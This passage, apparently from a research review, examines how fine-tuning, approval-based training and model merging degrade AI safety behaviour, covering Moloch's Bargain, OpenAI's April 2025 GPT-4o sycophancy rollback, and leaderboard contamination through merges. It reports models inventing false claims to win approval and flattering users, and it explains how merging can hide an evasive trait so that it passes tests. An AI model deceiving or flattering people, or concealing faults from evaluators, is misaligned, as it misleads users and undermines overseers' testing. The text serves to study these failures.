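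They start with the case in which it shouldn't. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the weights. If the model begins with ideal safety behaviour, the loss of safety from a small change is about

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $F$ records how strongly the model's answers to safety-related prompts respond to movement in each direction. Suppose only $d$ of the $n$ possible directions matter, each with sensitivity $\lambda$. A step of length $\eta$ in a random direction then causes an expected loss of

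$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u] \approx \frac{d}{n}\cdot\frac{\lambda\eta^2}{2}.$$

In a model with 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random update does on average one three-millionth of the damage of an equally long step straight along a sensitive direction, because it barely moves the weights in those directions.

But training updates aren't random, and learning the new task may require changing some of the weights that safety depends on. In that case, the model moves along a sensitive direction from the start, by an amount proportional to the training time $t$, and the damage grows with $t^2$.

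The proposed mechanism for apparently unrelated tasks is less direct. Let $x$ be a weight that the new task needs and $y$ a weight that safety depends on. At first the task gives training no reason to change $y$, so only $x$ moves, and $x \approx t$. But suppose that the further $x$ moves, the more the task benefits from lowering $y$, so that $y$ falls at a rate of $cx$. Then

$$y(t) \approx -\int_0^t c\,s\,ds = -\frac{c\,t^2}{2}, \qquad \Delta u \approx \tfrac12\lambda y^2 = \frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}.$$

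Doubling the training time now multiplies the damage by 16. The task score has no term for safety, so nothing pushes $y$ back.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version under what they call the Alignment Instability Condition. The condition holds when safety depends on a small set of directions in weight space, the task's first updates barely move the model along them, and later updates turn towards them. Early in training, the damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

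This damage is inevitable only when the condition holds, though they describe it simply as inevitable. Their experiments support the claim that a few directions dominate. They didn't test the fourth-power law, or whether updates bend towards those directions in a real model, which would take an enormous amount of computation. The decline that Shao and colleagues measured was gradual, with no sign of a slow start followed by a sudden drop, although the law covers only the earliest part of training.

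Another experiment measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the sensitive directions. When all the weights could change, datasets that led to more of this movement mostly produced more harmful models, with one clear exception. The link was much weaker for LoRA adapters. This fits the idea that overlap causes damage, but the overlap could have existed from the first step.

The damage also depended heavily on the model. Training on just 100 school maths problems raised a small Qwen model's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. The same problems raised a Llama model's score only from 1.11 to 1.38, and didn't raise it at all when the model was trained with LoRA.

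### From neglect to opposition

A metric can penalise a behaviour that its designers never thought about. In another of Shao and colleagues' tests, software rearranged the steps of a coding agent for 20 rounds, and the team kept the arrangement with the best coding score. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the model's weights didn't change. The winning arrangement looked harmless because it only made three attempts at each task and chose among them. But the choosing step tended to favour more detailed solutions, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal or a harmless imitation.

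Training on people's approval penalises honesty more directly, because approval and honesty often conflict. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured this in three simulated markets. Models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on the versions and picked one. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

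The team trained two models, each with 8 billion weights, on the majority's choices. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against their original versions on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading content. The results for text feedback were:

| Market | Model | Win rate above 50% | Deceptive messages, before and after |
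|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

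Deception rose in five of the six rows, but most of the increases are small. Each test set had 1,024 items, so the rise in sales is only three or four more deceptive messages. Qwen's deceptive social media posts rose from about 17 to about 49, the only increase in the table that is clearly larger than chance could produce. El and Zou ran the checks three times with consistent results, which shows that the checker is consistent but doesn't account for random variation in the messages the models wrote.

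The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

The approval gain seen in simulation also appeared with human participants, who chose the trained Llama sales model's product descriptions over the original version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). On social media, though, Llama won more approval while becoming more accurate, so winning more approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

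El and Zou trained each model for a single round. If deception wins approval, small increases in it could add up over repeated rounds, as the monthly rises in evasion do at the shop. Their experiment doesn't measure how quickly that would happen.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. The main source is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

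OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since the model's launch. For each update, it typically tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model. Reinforcement learning used several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers, and the balance between them shaped the result.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

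Testing changes separately can miss their combined effect on a penalised behaviour. Suppose flattery initially lowers a model's reward by 1.0 points, and each of three changes makes it 0.4 points more rewarding. With any one of the changes, flattery still lowers the reward by 0.6 points. With all three, it raises the reward by 0.2 points, so training starts to encourage it.

Before the release, OpenAI ran several kinds of checks:

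- **Automated tests** of maths, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good. OpenAI describes these tests as "a proxy for how useful our model is".
- **Safety tests** focused mainly on harm by malicious users, so flattery fell largely outside them.
- **A trial with a small share of users** suggested that people liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length. Some were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

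None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written specification for its models discourages it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery during training, they will probably also like a flattering model in a trial. The expert testers were useful because their judgement didn't depend on users' approval.

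The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

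The episode is good evidence that a developer can train and select a model on approval and miss the resulting sycophancy. It is weaker evidence of specification drift, because OpenAI doesn't say whether sycophancy had already been rising in earlier updates. The company also calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no measurements of how much each change contributed.

### Whether this is ordinary forgetting

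Catastrophic forgetting could explain many of these results even if the metric played no role, because safety training is often among the most recent and least extensive parts of a model's training.

This explanation is largely right for neglected behaviour. The data was harmless, the changes went both ways, and the method that moved models further usually did more damage. These losses don't count as specification drift under the working definition, because the metric doesn't set their direction. It also doesn't prevent them, since a model that has lost its safety training can still get the top score.

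The forgetting would have to be selective, because Bhatia and colleagues found no decline on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the clinical assistant kept its medical accuracy. Selective forgetting is compatible with the spring-like theory of Ji and colleagues, in which the effects of small datasets are the easiest to disturb. But some of the damage looked like a simple malfunction. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs without leaving a record, the clinical assistant neither helped nor refused, but repeated a stock sentence about regulations.

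In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, sycophancy worsened early in some supervised runs and then partly recovered. But one Qwen model trained on maths kept getting worse at following instructions about format and content. Its score had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last. According to the paper, behaviour that conflicts with the new task keeps deteriorating, while other behaviour can recover. The decline in this one run could also be forgetting that hadn't yet levelled off.

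A controlled experiment by Bhatia and colleagues separates the two explanations much better. They had a large model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one copy of a model to prefer the supportive answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. Both copies saw the same prompts and answers, so forgetting alone should have changed them in the same way.

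Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, moved the copies apart in the directions set by their preference data. On immigration, the copy that learned to prefer support became much more supportive, while the other moved part of the way towards opposition. A reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty hardly moved either copy, so a clear preference in the data doesn't guarantee a large shift.

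Neither *Moloch's Bargain* nor the GPT-4o post-mortem includes a comparison of this kind. *Moloch's Bargain* compares its trained models with the originals. It would also need models trained on randomly chosen messages, because a model trained on its own output might invent more details whichever messages the audience picked. GPT-4o changed in the direction that users' approval would favour, but a model that had merely forgotten its training against flattery might have behaved similarly. OpenAI could test this by repeating the update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward.

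## What merging carries from parent models to the merged model

A merged model can inherit a parent's faults along with its skills. Whether it inherits a trait depends most on whether the other parents share it, but also on the size of each parent's task vector, the mixing weight and the merging method.

### How the methods combine weights

Linear averaging takes a weighted mean of the parents. If the mixing weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one, then

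$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model that all the parents started from and $\tau_i$ is the task vector of parent $i$. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, add the task vectors together and scale the total:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i.$$

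The scaling factor $\lambda$ is chosen using held-out validation data. With two parents, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the average of the two models, while $\lambda = 1$ applies both parents' changes at full strength.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line. The midpoint of a straight line between two arrows of equal length is shorter than either arrow, and the arc avoids this shrinkage. As *SimMerge* (2026) describes the method, it scales each layer's weights to length one, finds the angle $\varphi$ between the two models, and interpolates along the arc. The standard formula is

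$$\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\hat\theta_1 + \frac{\sin(\alpha\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\hat\theta_2.$$

The weights of models fine-tuned from the same starting model usually point in almost the same direction, so the arc between them is nearly straight. MergeKit treats two layers as parallel when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.9995. At that threshold, the factors that multiply the two layers in an equal mix differ from one half by about one part in 8,000.

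TIES works on task vectors. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, give three steps:

1. **Trim.** Keep the largest entries of each task vector, usually the top 20%, and set the others to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the parents' remaining entries and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. **Merge.** Average the entries that have the elected sign, leaving out zeros and entries with the opposite sign.

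The method prevents parents that change a weight in opposite directions from cancelling each other out. But it chooses the direction by the total size of the changes, so one parent with a large change can override several parents with small changes in the other direction.

DARE, as described in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), randomly sets entries of the task vectors to zero before another method merges them. Each entry $\tau$ is dropped with probability $p$, and the remaining entries are multiplied by $1/(1-p)$ so that each entry's expected value stays the same, since $(1-p)\cdot\tau/(1-p) = \tau$. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on performance. This worked for ordinary fine-tuning, which typically changed each weight by less than 0.002, but not after continued pretraining, where the changes reached about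 0.03.

### A merge worked by hand

In this example, the shop's engineers merge two versions of their assistant, one fine-tuned for candour and one for sales. To keep the arithmetic short, the model has only four weights, and TIES keeps the two largest entries of each task vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour vector | +0.30 | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
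| Sales vector | +1.00 | −1.20 | +0.40 | +0.80 |
| Linear average | +0.65 | −0.475 | +0.15 | +0.425 |
| TIES | +0.65 | −1.20 | 0 | 0 |

The two task vectors are at right angles, so overall they don't oppose each other. The sales vector is more than four times as long as the candour vector (1.80 against 0.41). Averaging halves both, so their ratio stays the same and the merged vector points almost entirely in the sales direction, with a cosine of 0.98 to the sales vector and 0.22 to the candour vector.

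TIES damages candour much more. At weight 2, the sales entry of −1.20 is larger in magnitude than the candour entry of +0.25, so TIES discards the candour entry and keeps the sales entry at full size. The merged model has moved 65% as far along the sales vector as the sales model did. Along the candour vector, it has moved backwards by 64% of the distance that the candour model moved forwards. The merged assistant has partly unlearned candour, even though the engineers gave both parents equal weight.

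### When refusal overwrote recognition

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, ran into this imbalance with two safety skills. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. One learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. They then merged the copies in equal parts:

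| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, so the weight changes for the two skills didn't oppose each other overall. But the refusing parent had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading parent on 9,000, and the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. Where the two vectors had opposite signs, the refusal vector's sign prevailed 73.5% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the difference in size caused the collapse.

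To test this, they retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples. Grading accuracy stayed at 10.5% or below with linear averaging, SLERP and TIES. It improved only with DARE-TIES, to 20.0%, and that model's refusal rate dropped to 29.2%. The retrained parent also refused less often before merging, at 77.0%, so the test changed both the amount of training data and the strength of the parent's refusal behaviour.

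Vector size explains the TIES result better than the linear one, because linear averaging halves the grading vector whatever its partner looks like. The grading skill may not survive at half strength. Halving the vector without merging it would test this. Random guessing among four equally common grades would be right 25% of the time, so scores below 1% suggest that the merged models mostly weren't giving a grade at all. The accuracy scores can't distinguish a model that no longer recognised harm from one that recognised it but refused to discuss it.

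### Traits that both parents share

The strongest evidence on inheritance comes from Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They used LoRA adapters that earlier researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. The two kinds of adapter have different trained faults, but both also show emergent misalignment, meaning they give harmful answers to general questions unrelated to medicine or money.

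Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical and financial adapters linearly, and compared the merged model's rate of broad misalignment with the rate expected from a weighted average of its parents. They also merged the medical adapter with a benign one, whose task vector they scaled to the same size. The table gives the percentage of broad misalignment that remained:

| Weight of the partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
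|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

The merged models kept 83–96% of the trait at every mixing weight when the partner model was misaligned, but almost none of it when mixed equally with a benign partner.

The arithmetic of averaging suggests why. Suppose the two task vectors have a part $s$ in common and the parts $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their own. Then

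$$(1-\lambda)(s + u_1) + \lambda(s + u_2) = s + (1-\lambda)u_1 + \lambda u_2.$$

The part common to the parent models keeps its full strength at any mixing weight, while the parts specific to each parent shrink. Earlier work found that emergent misalignment from different datasets converges on a similar direction inside the model, which would make $s$ large.

The results depend on how a language model judged the answers. It agreed well with a second judge from another developer, and a human annotator agreed with it on 90% of a sample of 62 answers. Zhou and Rodolà tested only merges of adapters, not complete models.

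### When only one parent has the trait

When the misaligned model was merged with a benign partner, broad misalignment declined much faster than the misaligned task vector shrank. At a partner weight of 40%, the merged Qwen model still had 60% of the misaligned task vector but only 10% of the misbehaviour. The mixing weight is therefore a poor predictor of how much of a trait will remain after merging.

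The narrow fault survived merging better than the broad one. In the same Qwen merge, 37% of the bad medical advice remained. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two faults in 28 combinations of model and mixing weight. The narrow fault survived significantly better in 22 of them, and the broad fault did so in none. Adding two more benign partners, one trained on maths and the other on retrieval, brought the count for the narrow fault to 44 of 56, while the count for the broad fault stayed at zero.

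They attribute the difference to redundancy. When they kept random subsets of a misaligned adapter's entries, without merging it with anything, the narrow fault survived better than the broad one in all 30 comparisons. With 60% of the entries kept, the Qwen models retained about 30% of the narrow fault and no more than about 10% of the broad one.

Merged models are easy to misjudge because broad misbehaviour, which would have been the warning sign, fades first. A developer who merges a suspicious model with benign ones might test the result with general questions, find nothing wrong, and release a model that still gives dangerous medical advice.

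The partner's strength matters as well as its weight. Zhou and Rodolà repeated some merges without scaling the partner to match. The maths adapter gave the same pattern as before, but the strongly aligned retrieval adapter removed both faults at a weight of only 10%.

The merging method also affects how much carries over. With a benign partner at 10%, linear averaging left the Qwen model with 85% of both its broad misalignment and its narrow fault, while TIES left 48% and 66% respectively. DARE behaved much like linear averaging. TIES thus removed more of everything the adapter had learned, and its effect was somewhat stronger on the broad misalignment. But Yadav and colleagues found that TIES preserved ordinary task skills better than its rivals in most of their tests, so a method's ranking on those skills doesn't carry over to these adapters.

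Trimming alone doesn't account for the damage. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest 25% of the entries in a Qwen adapter, 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow fault remained. Keeping a random 25% preserved neither. DARE also drops entries at random, but it enlarges the ones it keeps, which Zhou and Rodolà don't mention doing in this test. That may explain why the two results look inconsistent. Yu and colleagues found that dropping even 30% or 40% of the entries without enlarging the rest noticeably worsened their models.

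### Averaging dilutes faults and safeguards alike

Dilution is useful when each parent has a different fault. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained six sentiment classifiers on film reviews and planted a different shortcut in each, such as a special marker that revealed the correct label. Averaging all six produced a merged model that lost nearly all the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than its parents. A single model trained on all the data kept more of the shortcuts. But when two parents shared a shortcut, the merged model kept it.

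The same thing happened with more realistic faults. Zaman and colleagues averaged a classifier biased by the age of a tweet's author with one biased by gender. The gap between its predictions for older and younger authors fell by about two thirds, while accuracy dropped from 87.7% to 87.1%. They chose mixing weights that gave low bias, so this is a favourable case. They also fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on overlapping sets of news articles and averaged them. The merged model kept almost all of its parents' memorisation of the shared articles but lost much of it for the rest. These tests used small, old models and only linear averaging.

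One parent may also have safety training that another lacks. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with the pretrained models they came from, because instruction tuning had made them far too confident in their answers. Merging reduced this overconfidence, and some merged models were more accurate than both parents.

The merged models were much less safe on ToxiGen, a toxic-text test where higher scores are better. The instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 and its pretrained parent 43.2. A merge with 10% of the pretrained model scored 58.2, keeping only 15 of the 43 points that instruction tuning had added. An equal mix scored 43.3, about the same as the pretrained model. For Qwen2.5-7B, merging in 10% of the pretrained model lowered the score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3.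 Hu and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a separate test, and it hardly changed in either model.

Hu and colleagues argue that such a merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", and that the base model is already public. Their results don't fully support this, since all nine Qwen merges scored between 1 and 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen. The argument also doesn't help a developer whose users already rely on the safer model.

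A developer could easily choose such a merge by accident. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, the most accurate Gemma merge contained 40% of the instruction-tuned model. It scored 44.3%, against 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model, and its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was less than half as large. But its ToxiGen score was down to 43.3. The developer would have had some warning from a test of instruction following, where the score fell from 77.1% to 40.7%.

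According to Choudhary and colleagues' summary, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. Dilution can explain both this and the seemingly conflicting result from Zhou and Rodolà, in which merging with a benign partner wiped out misalignment, although neither team tested the explanation directly. Averaging weakens whatever the parents don't share, so the merged model improves if the unshared trait is a learned fault and gets worse if it is a learned habit of refusing.

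Developers can also merge models deliberately to pass on safety training. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolated between the task vectors of a specialist model and a safety-trained one. The merged specialists were safer and kept their usefulness. A safeguard that only one parent has can therefore survive merging, at least when the developer chooses the parents and the mix with safety in mind.

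Merging more models doesn't always dilute their faults further. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, merged 3, 6, 9 and 12 models trained to be helpful, honest or harmless. Filtering out extreme values improved the result, and helped more as the number of models grew. They take this as a sign that noise from the preference data was building up. Their merging method adds the main components of the task vectors, whereas averaging would have shrunk errors the models didn't share.

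### Traits that only joint training produces

Some abilities appear only when one model learns two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied this with activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it reads text). One oracle had learned to classify activations, another had learned to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third had learned both together. The test, which none of the oracles had practised, was to find a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal.

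The jointly trained oracle found the word in 23.7% of cases, while neither single-task oracle got above 9.5%. The best merge of the two beat both parents at 12.6%, but this was only about half the joint oracle's rate, even though the merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification ability.

The obstacle was that a weighted merge of two parents can produce only combinations of their two task vectors. In the Qwen model, the best such combination captured 37% of the squared length of the joint oracle's task vector, and the rest lay in directions that neither parent had moved in. This missing part scored 0% by itself, but as Zhou and Rodolà added it back to the best combination, accuracy rose almost linearly to 23.7%.

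A developer therefore can't count on merging separately trained parts to produce an ability that depends on joint training, and a harmful trait that depends on joint training should be equally hard to rebuild this way. The evidence covers only one ability and one kind of model, so some merges could still produce surprising behaviour that their parent models lack.

### Repeated merging in a pool of related models

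Zhou and Rodolà merged each set of parents only once. Claims about repeated merging within a pool of related models are therefore inferences from their results and from the arithmetic of averaging.

Suppose developers repeatedly pick pairs of models at random from a large pool, average each pair, and use the results as the next pool. Anything all the models share, including any fault, stays at full strength, and no amount of averaging within the pool could remove it. The differences between models shrink, because averaging two independent models halves the variance. After ten rounds, typical differences would be about 3% of their original size. A fault that started in a few models would be spread thinly across all of them, and would probably no longer show in their behaviour.

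Models descended from the same parent are likely to share faults. The six classifiers that Zaman and colleagues averaged each had a different shortcut, but the shop's variants all start from last month's winner, so they inherit the same evasive habits, and averaging them leaves those habits in place.

When only some parents carry a fault, much would depend on how many do. If evasion faded in the same way as the Qwen model's broad misalignment, an average of ten assistants, six of them evasive, would keep about 10% of the original evasion. If the engineers first dropped the two assistants with the lowest ratings, and both were honest, six of the remaining eight would be evasive and their average would keep about half of it. If the engineers dropped all four honest assistants, the average would keep nearly all of it. Merging itself does not favour evasion in this example, but selecting parents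 by their ratings determines which traits they share.

Averaging can also hide a fault without removing it. Suppose engineers average each of two evasive assistants with a different honest one. Both merged models contain the evasive change at half strength and may pass every test. If someone later adds their task vectors together with $\lambda = 1$, the two halves add up to the full change, and the evasion could return in a model whose parents both looked honest. A record of lineage would show that both parents had an evasive ancestor.

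## Merges and model variants chosen by leaderboard score

People who merge models often rely on scores, either by searching automatically for high-scoring merges or by choosing parent models from the top of a public leaderboard. Some companies also test many private variants of a model on a leaderboard before releasing one.

### Searching for a merge recipe

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They started with three published models, one good at Japanese and two good at maths in English, all descended from Mistral-7B. Someone merging these by hand would have to guess how much of each to use. Akiba and colleagues left the search to an evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES:

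1. A recipe is a list of six numbers, two for each parent. One sets how much of the parent's task vector to keep, and the other how heavily to weight it.
2. The algorithm starts with all six numbers at 0.5 and makes nine random variations on that recipe.
3. Software merges the parents according to each recipe, using DARE and TIES together, and the merged model answers 1,069 maths problems. An answer counts only if the final number is right and the reasoning is in Japanese.
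4. CMA-ES shifts the next batch of recipes towards those with the most correct answers.
5. After 1,000 recipes, the team keeps the one with the highest score.

The problems come from the test set of GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths questions. The first 250 of its 1,319 test questions were already available in Japanese in another benchmark, MGSM. Akiba and colleagues reserved those 250 for the final test and translated the other 1,069 for the search. They didn't use GSM8K's separate training questions for the search because the open maths models had already trained on them, so those questions couldn't be used to measure how well a merge solved new problems.

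| Model | Reserved maths test | Average of nine Japanese tests |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| First maths parent | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Second maths parent | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Merge with standard settings (DARE-TIES) | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tune on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% | 55.9 |
| Merge found by the search | 52.0% | 70.5 |

The reserved questions matter because the winner's score in the search is partly luck. With 1,069 problems, the standard error of a score is about 1.5 percentage points, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good recipes could score up to 5 points too high. The final test has a larger standard error, about 3 points, but doesn't have this bias. The winner beat its best parent by 22 points.

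A held-out test of the same kind can't reveal damage to behaviour that the score doesn't measure. About half of the winner's gain over the Japanese parent in the last column comes from maths, one of the nine tests. On the test of whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell from 72.1 to 65.7. Akiba and colleagues also saw merged models give illogical answers, and they didn't study alignment.

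The team also tried a second kind of merge, which leaves the weights unchanged and stacks layers selected by the search from two models. Stacking layers from the winning merge and the Japanese parent raised the final score to 55.2%. This figure is less reliable because the extra 3.2 points amount to only eight questions, and the team tried every pairing and order of the models and reported the best results.

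### The cost of searching, and merges without a search

Scoring 1,000 recipes on 1,069 problems requires more than a million answers. According to Crisostomi's thesis, the MERGE³ framework cuts this computation by a factor of up to 50 by using fewer problems. Using a fiftieth of the problems, with no other change, would leave 21 and raise the standard error of each score to about 11 points. Among 1,000 equally good recipes, the top scorer could by chance look 35 points better than it was. MERGE³ reduces this error with better statistical estimates, but the chosen recipe should still be tested on problems that were not used in the search.

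Merging without a search gains much less. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models and 12 published fine-tunes of each, without trying to pick ones that complemented each other. They merged random sets of 2 to 12 fine-tunes and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, and the average fine-tune scored 1.1 points lower.

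Plain addition of task vectors was the only one of the six merging methods that reliably helped. Its merges of six or more models always beat the base model, and its merges of all 12 beat it by an average of 1.0 point. TIES gained 0.1 points with 12 models, and the worst method lost 5.4. Hitit and colleagues also report that merges often beat the best single fine-tune, but that comparison is hard to trust because their figures show some single fine-tunes scoring higher than the reported best.

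If indiscriminate merging raises scores by about one point, a merge that gains several points on a leaderboard needs further explanation. Its parents may complement each other unusually well, as the Japanese and maths models did. Its maker may have tried many recipes and kept the highest-scoring one, or one of its parents may have been trained on test data.

Akiba and colleagues describe the Automerger experiment, which had no protection against the last two. It merged two models picked at random from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and any merge that scored well enough could join the top 20 and be used in later merges. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this would produce models overfitted to the leaderboard's tests. Automerger's creator mainly wanted to gather data about merging, not to make better models.

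### The Marcoroni-7B-v3 merges

Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts most openly published models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard ranked models on public benchmarks, including GSM8K, so anyone could train on the test questions, either deliberately or by accident through a dataset that contained them.

On the leaderboard's discussion board, rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* described what had happened with a model called Marcoroni-7B-v3. The model scored well, but some people suspected that it had trained on test questions. In rishiraj's account, the response to these suspicions came late, and people who didn't know about them merged the model into many of their own. Its descendants stayed on the leaderboard even after the model itself had disappeared. Participants traced one line of descent:

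1. Someone made the merge MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling partly from una-cybertron-7b-v2.
2. An account named AIDC-ai-business trained that merge on preference comparisons and published the result as Marcoroni-7B-v3.
3. A user named mlabonne used Marcoroni-7B-v3 in the merge Marcoro14-7B-slerp.
4. Argilla published a descendant, distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp.
5. From this came two more of mlabonne's models, Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B.

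Nobody in the discussion disputed this ancestry, but the contamination was an allegation. The leaderboard's maintainers had flagged version 3 of una-cybertron as contaminated, and rishiraj pointed out that version 2 shared a dataset with it. Another participant replied that version 2 had no flag and urged care with accusations, but also found Marcoroni "very suspicious", partly because it had since disappeared from Hugging Face. The maintainers never flagged Marcoroni either, but they said they don't usually flag deleted models, so the missing flag doesn't show that it was uncontaminated.

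One participant called Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B "definitely contaminated" because of their ancestry. That goes beyond the evidence, since nobody in the discussion presented a contamination test of Marcoroni. Participants also suspected UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset that could have separately introduced test questions into related models.

The scale of the problem is also uncertain, as two people gave impressions of it rather than counts. One, who had looked through the best models with 7 billion parameters, reported that most were merges of contaminated models. The other, a developer called fblgit, said that consistent flagging would have to cover every such model in the top fifty.

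The maker of the una-cybertron models, fblgit, had an interest in the outcome but offered the most substantial defence of the merges. Leaked GSM8K questions, fblgit argued, couldn't add two whole points on ARC, a set of science exam questions. In fblgit's view, the models had really improved, users could tell, and the remedy was to replace GSM8K and score everything again. Although mlabonne wanted all the affected models flagged, "including mine of course", and had begun rebuilding from cleaner parents, mlabonne agreed that the merges seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models.

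A maintainer made a related point in another discussion, *Brainstorming*, started by xxyyy123: a contaminated model isn't necessarily a bad one. A participant there compared the base Mistral-7B with the best score that any of its fine-tunes had reached on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | +35.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +30.6 |
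| ARC (science exams) | +13.1 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | +5.1 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | +4.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +1.1 |

The two largest gains are on the two benchmarks that participants most suspected of leaking. That fits the allegation, but fine-tuning can also teach a model to do school maths. The gain on ARC gives fblgit's argument some support, although ARC's questions were also public. To tell leakage from real improvement, someone would have to write new questions of the same kinds and test both the merges and clean models on them.

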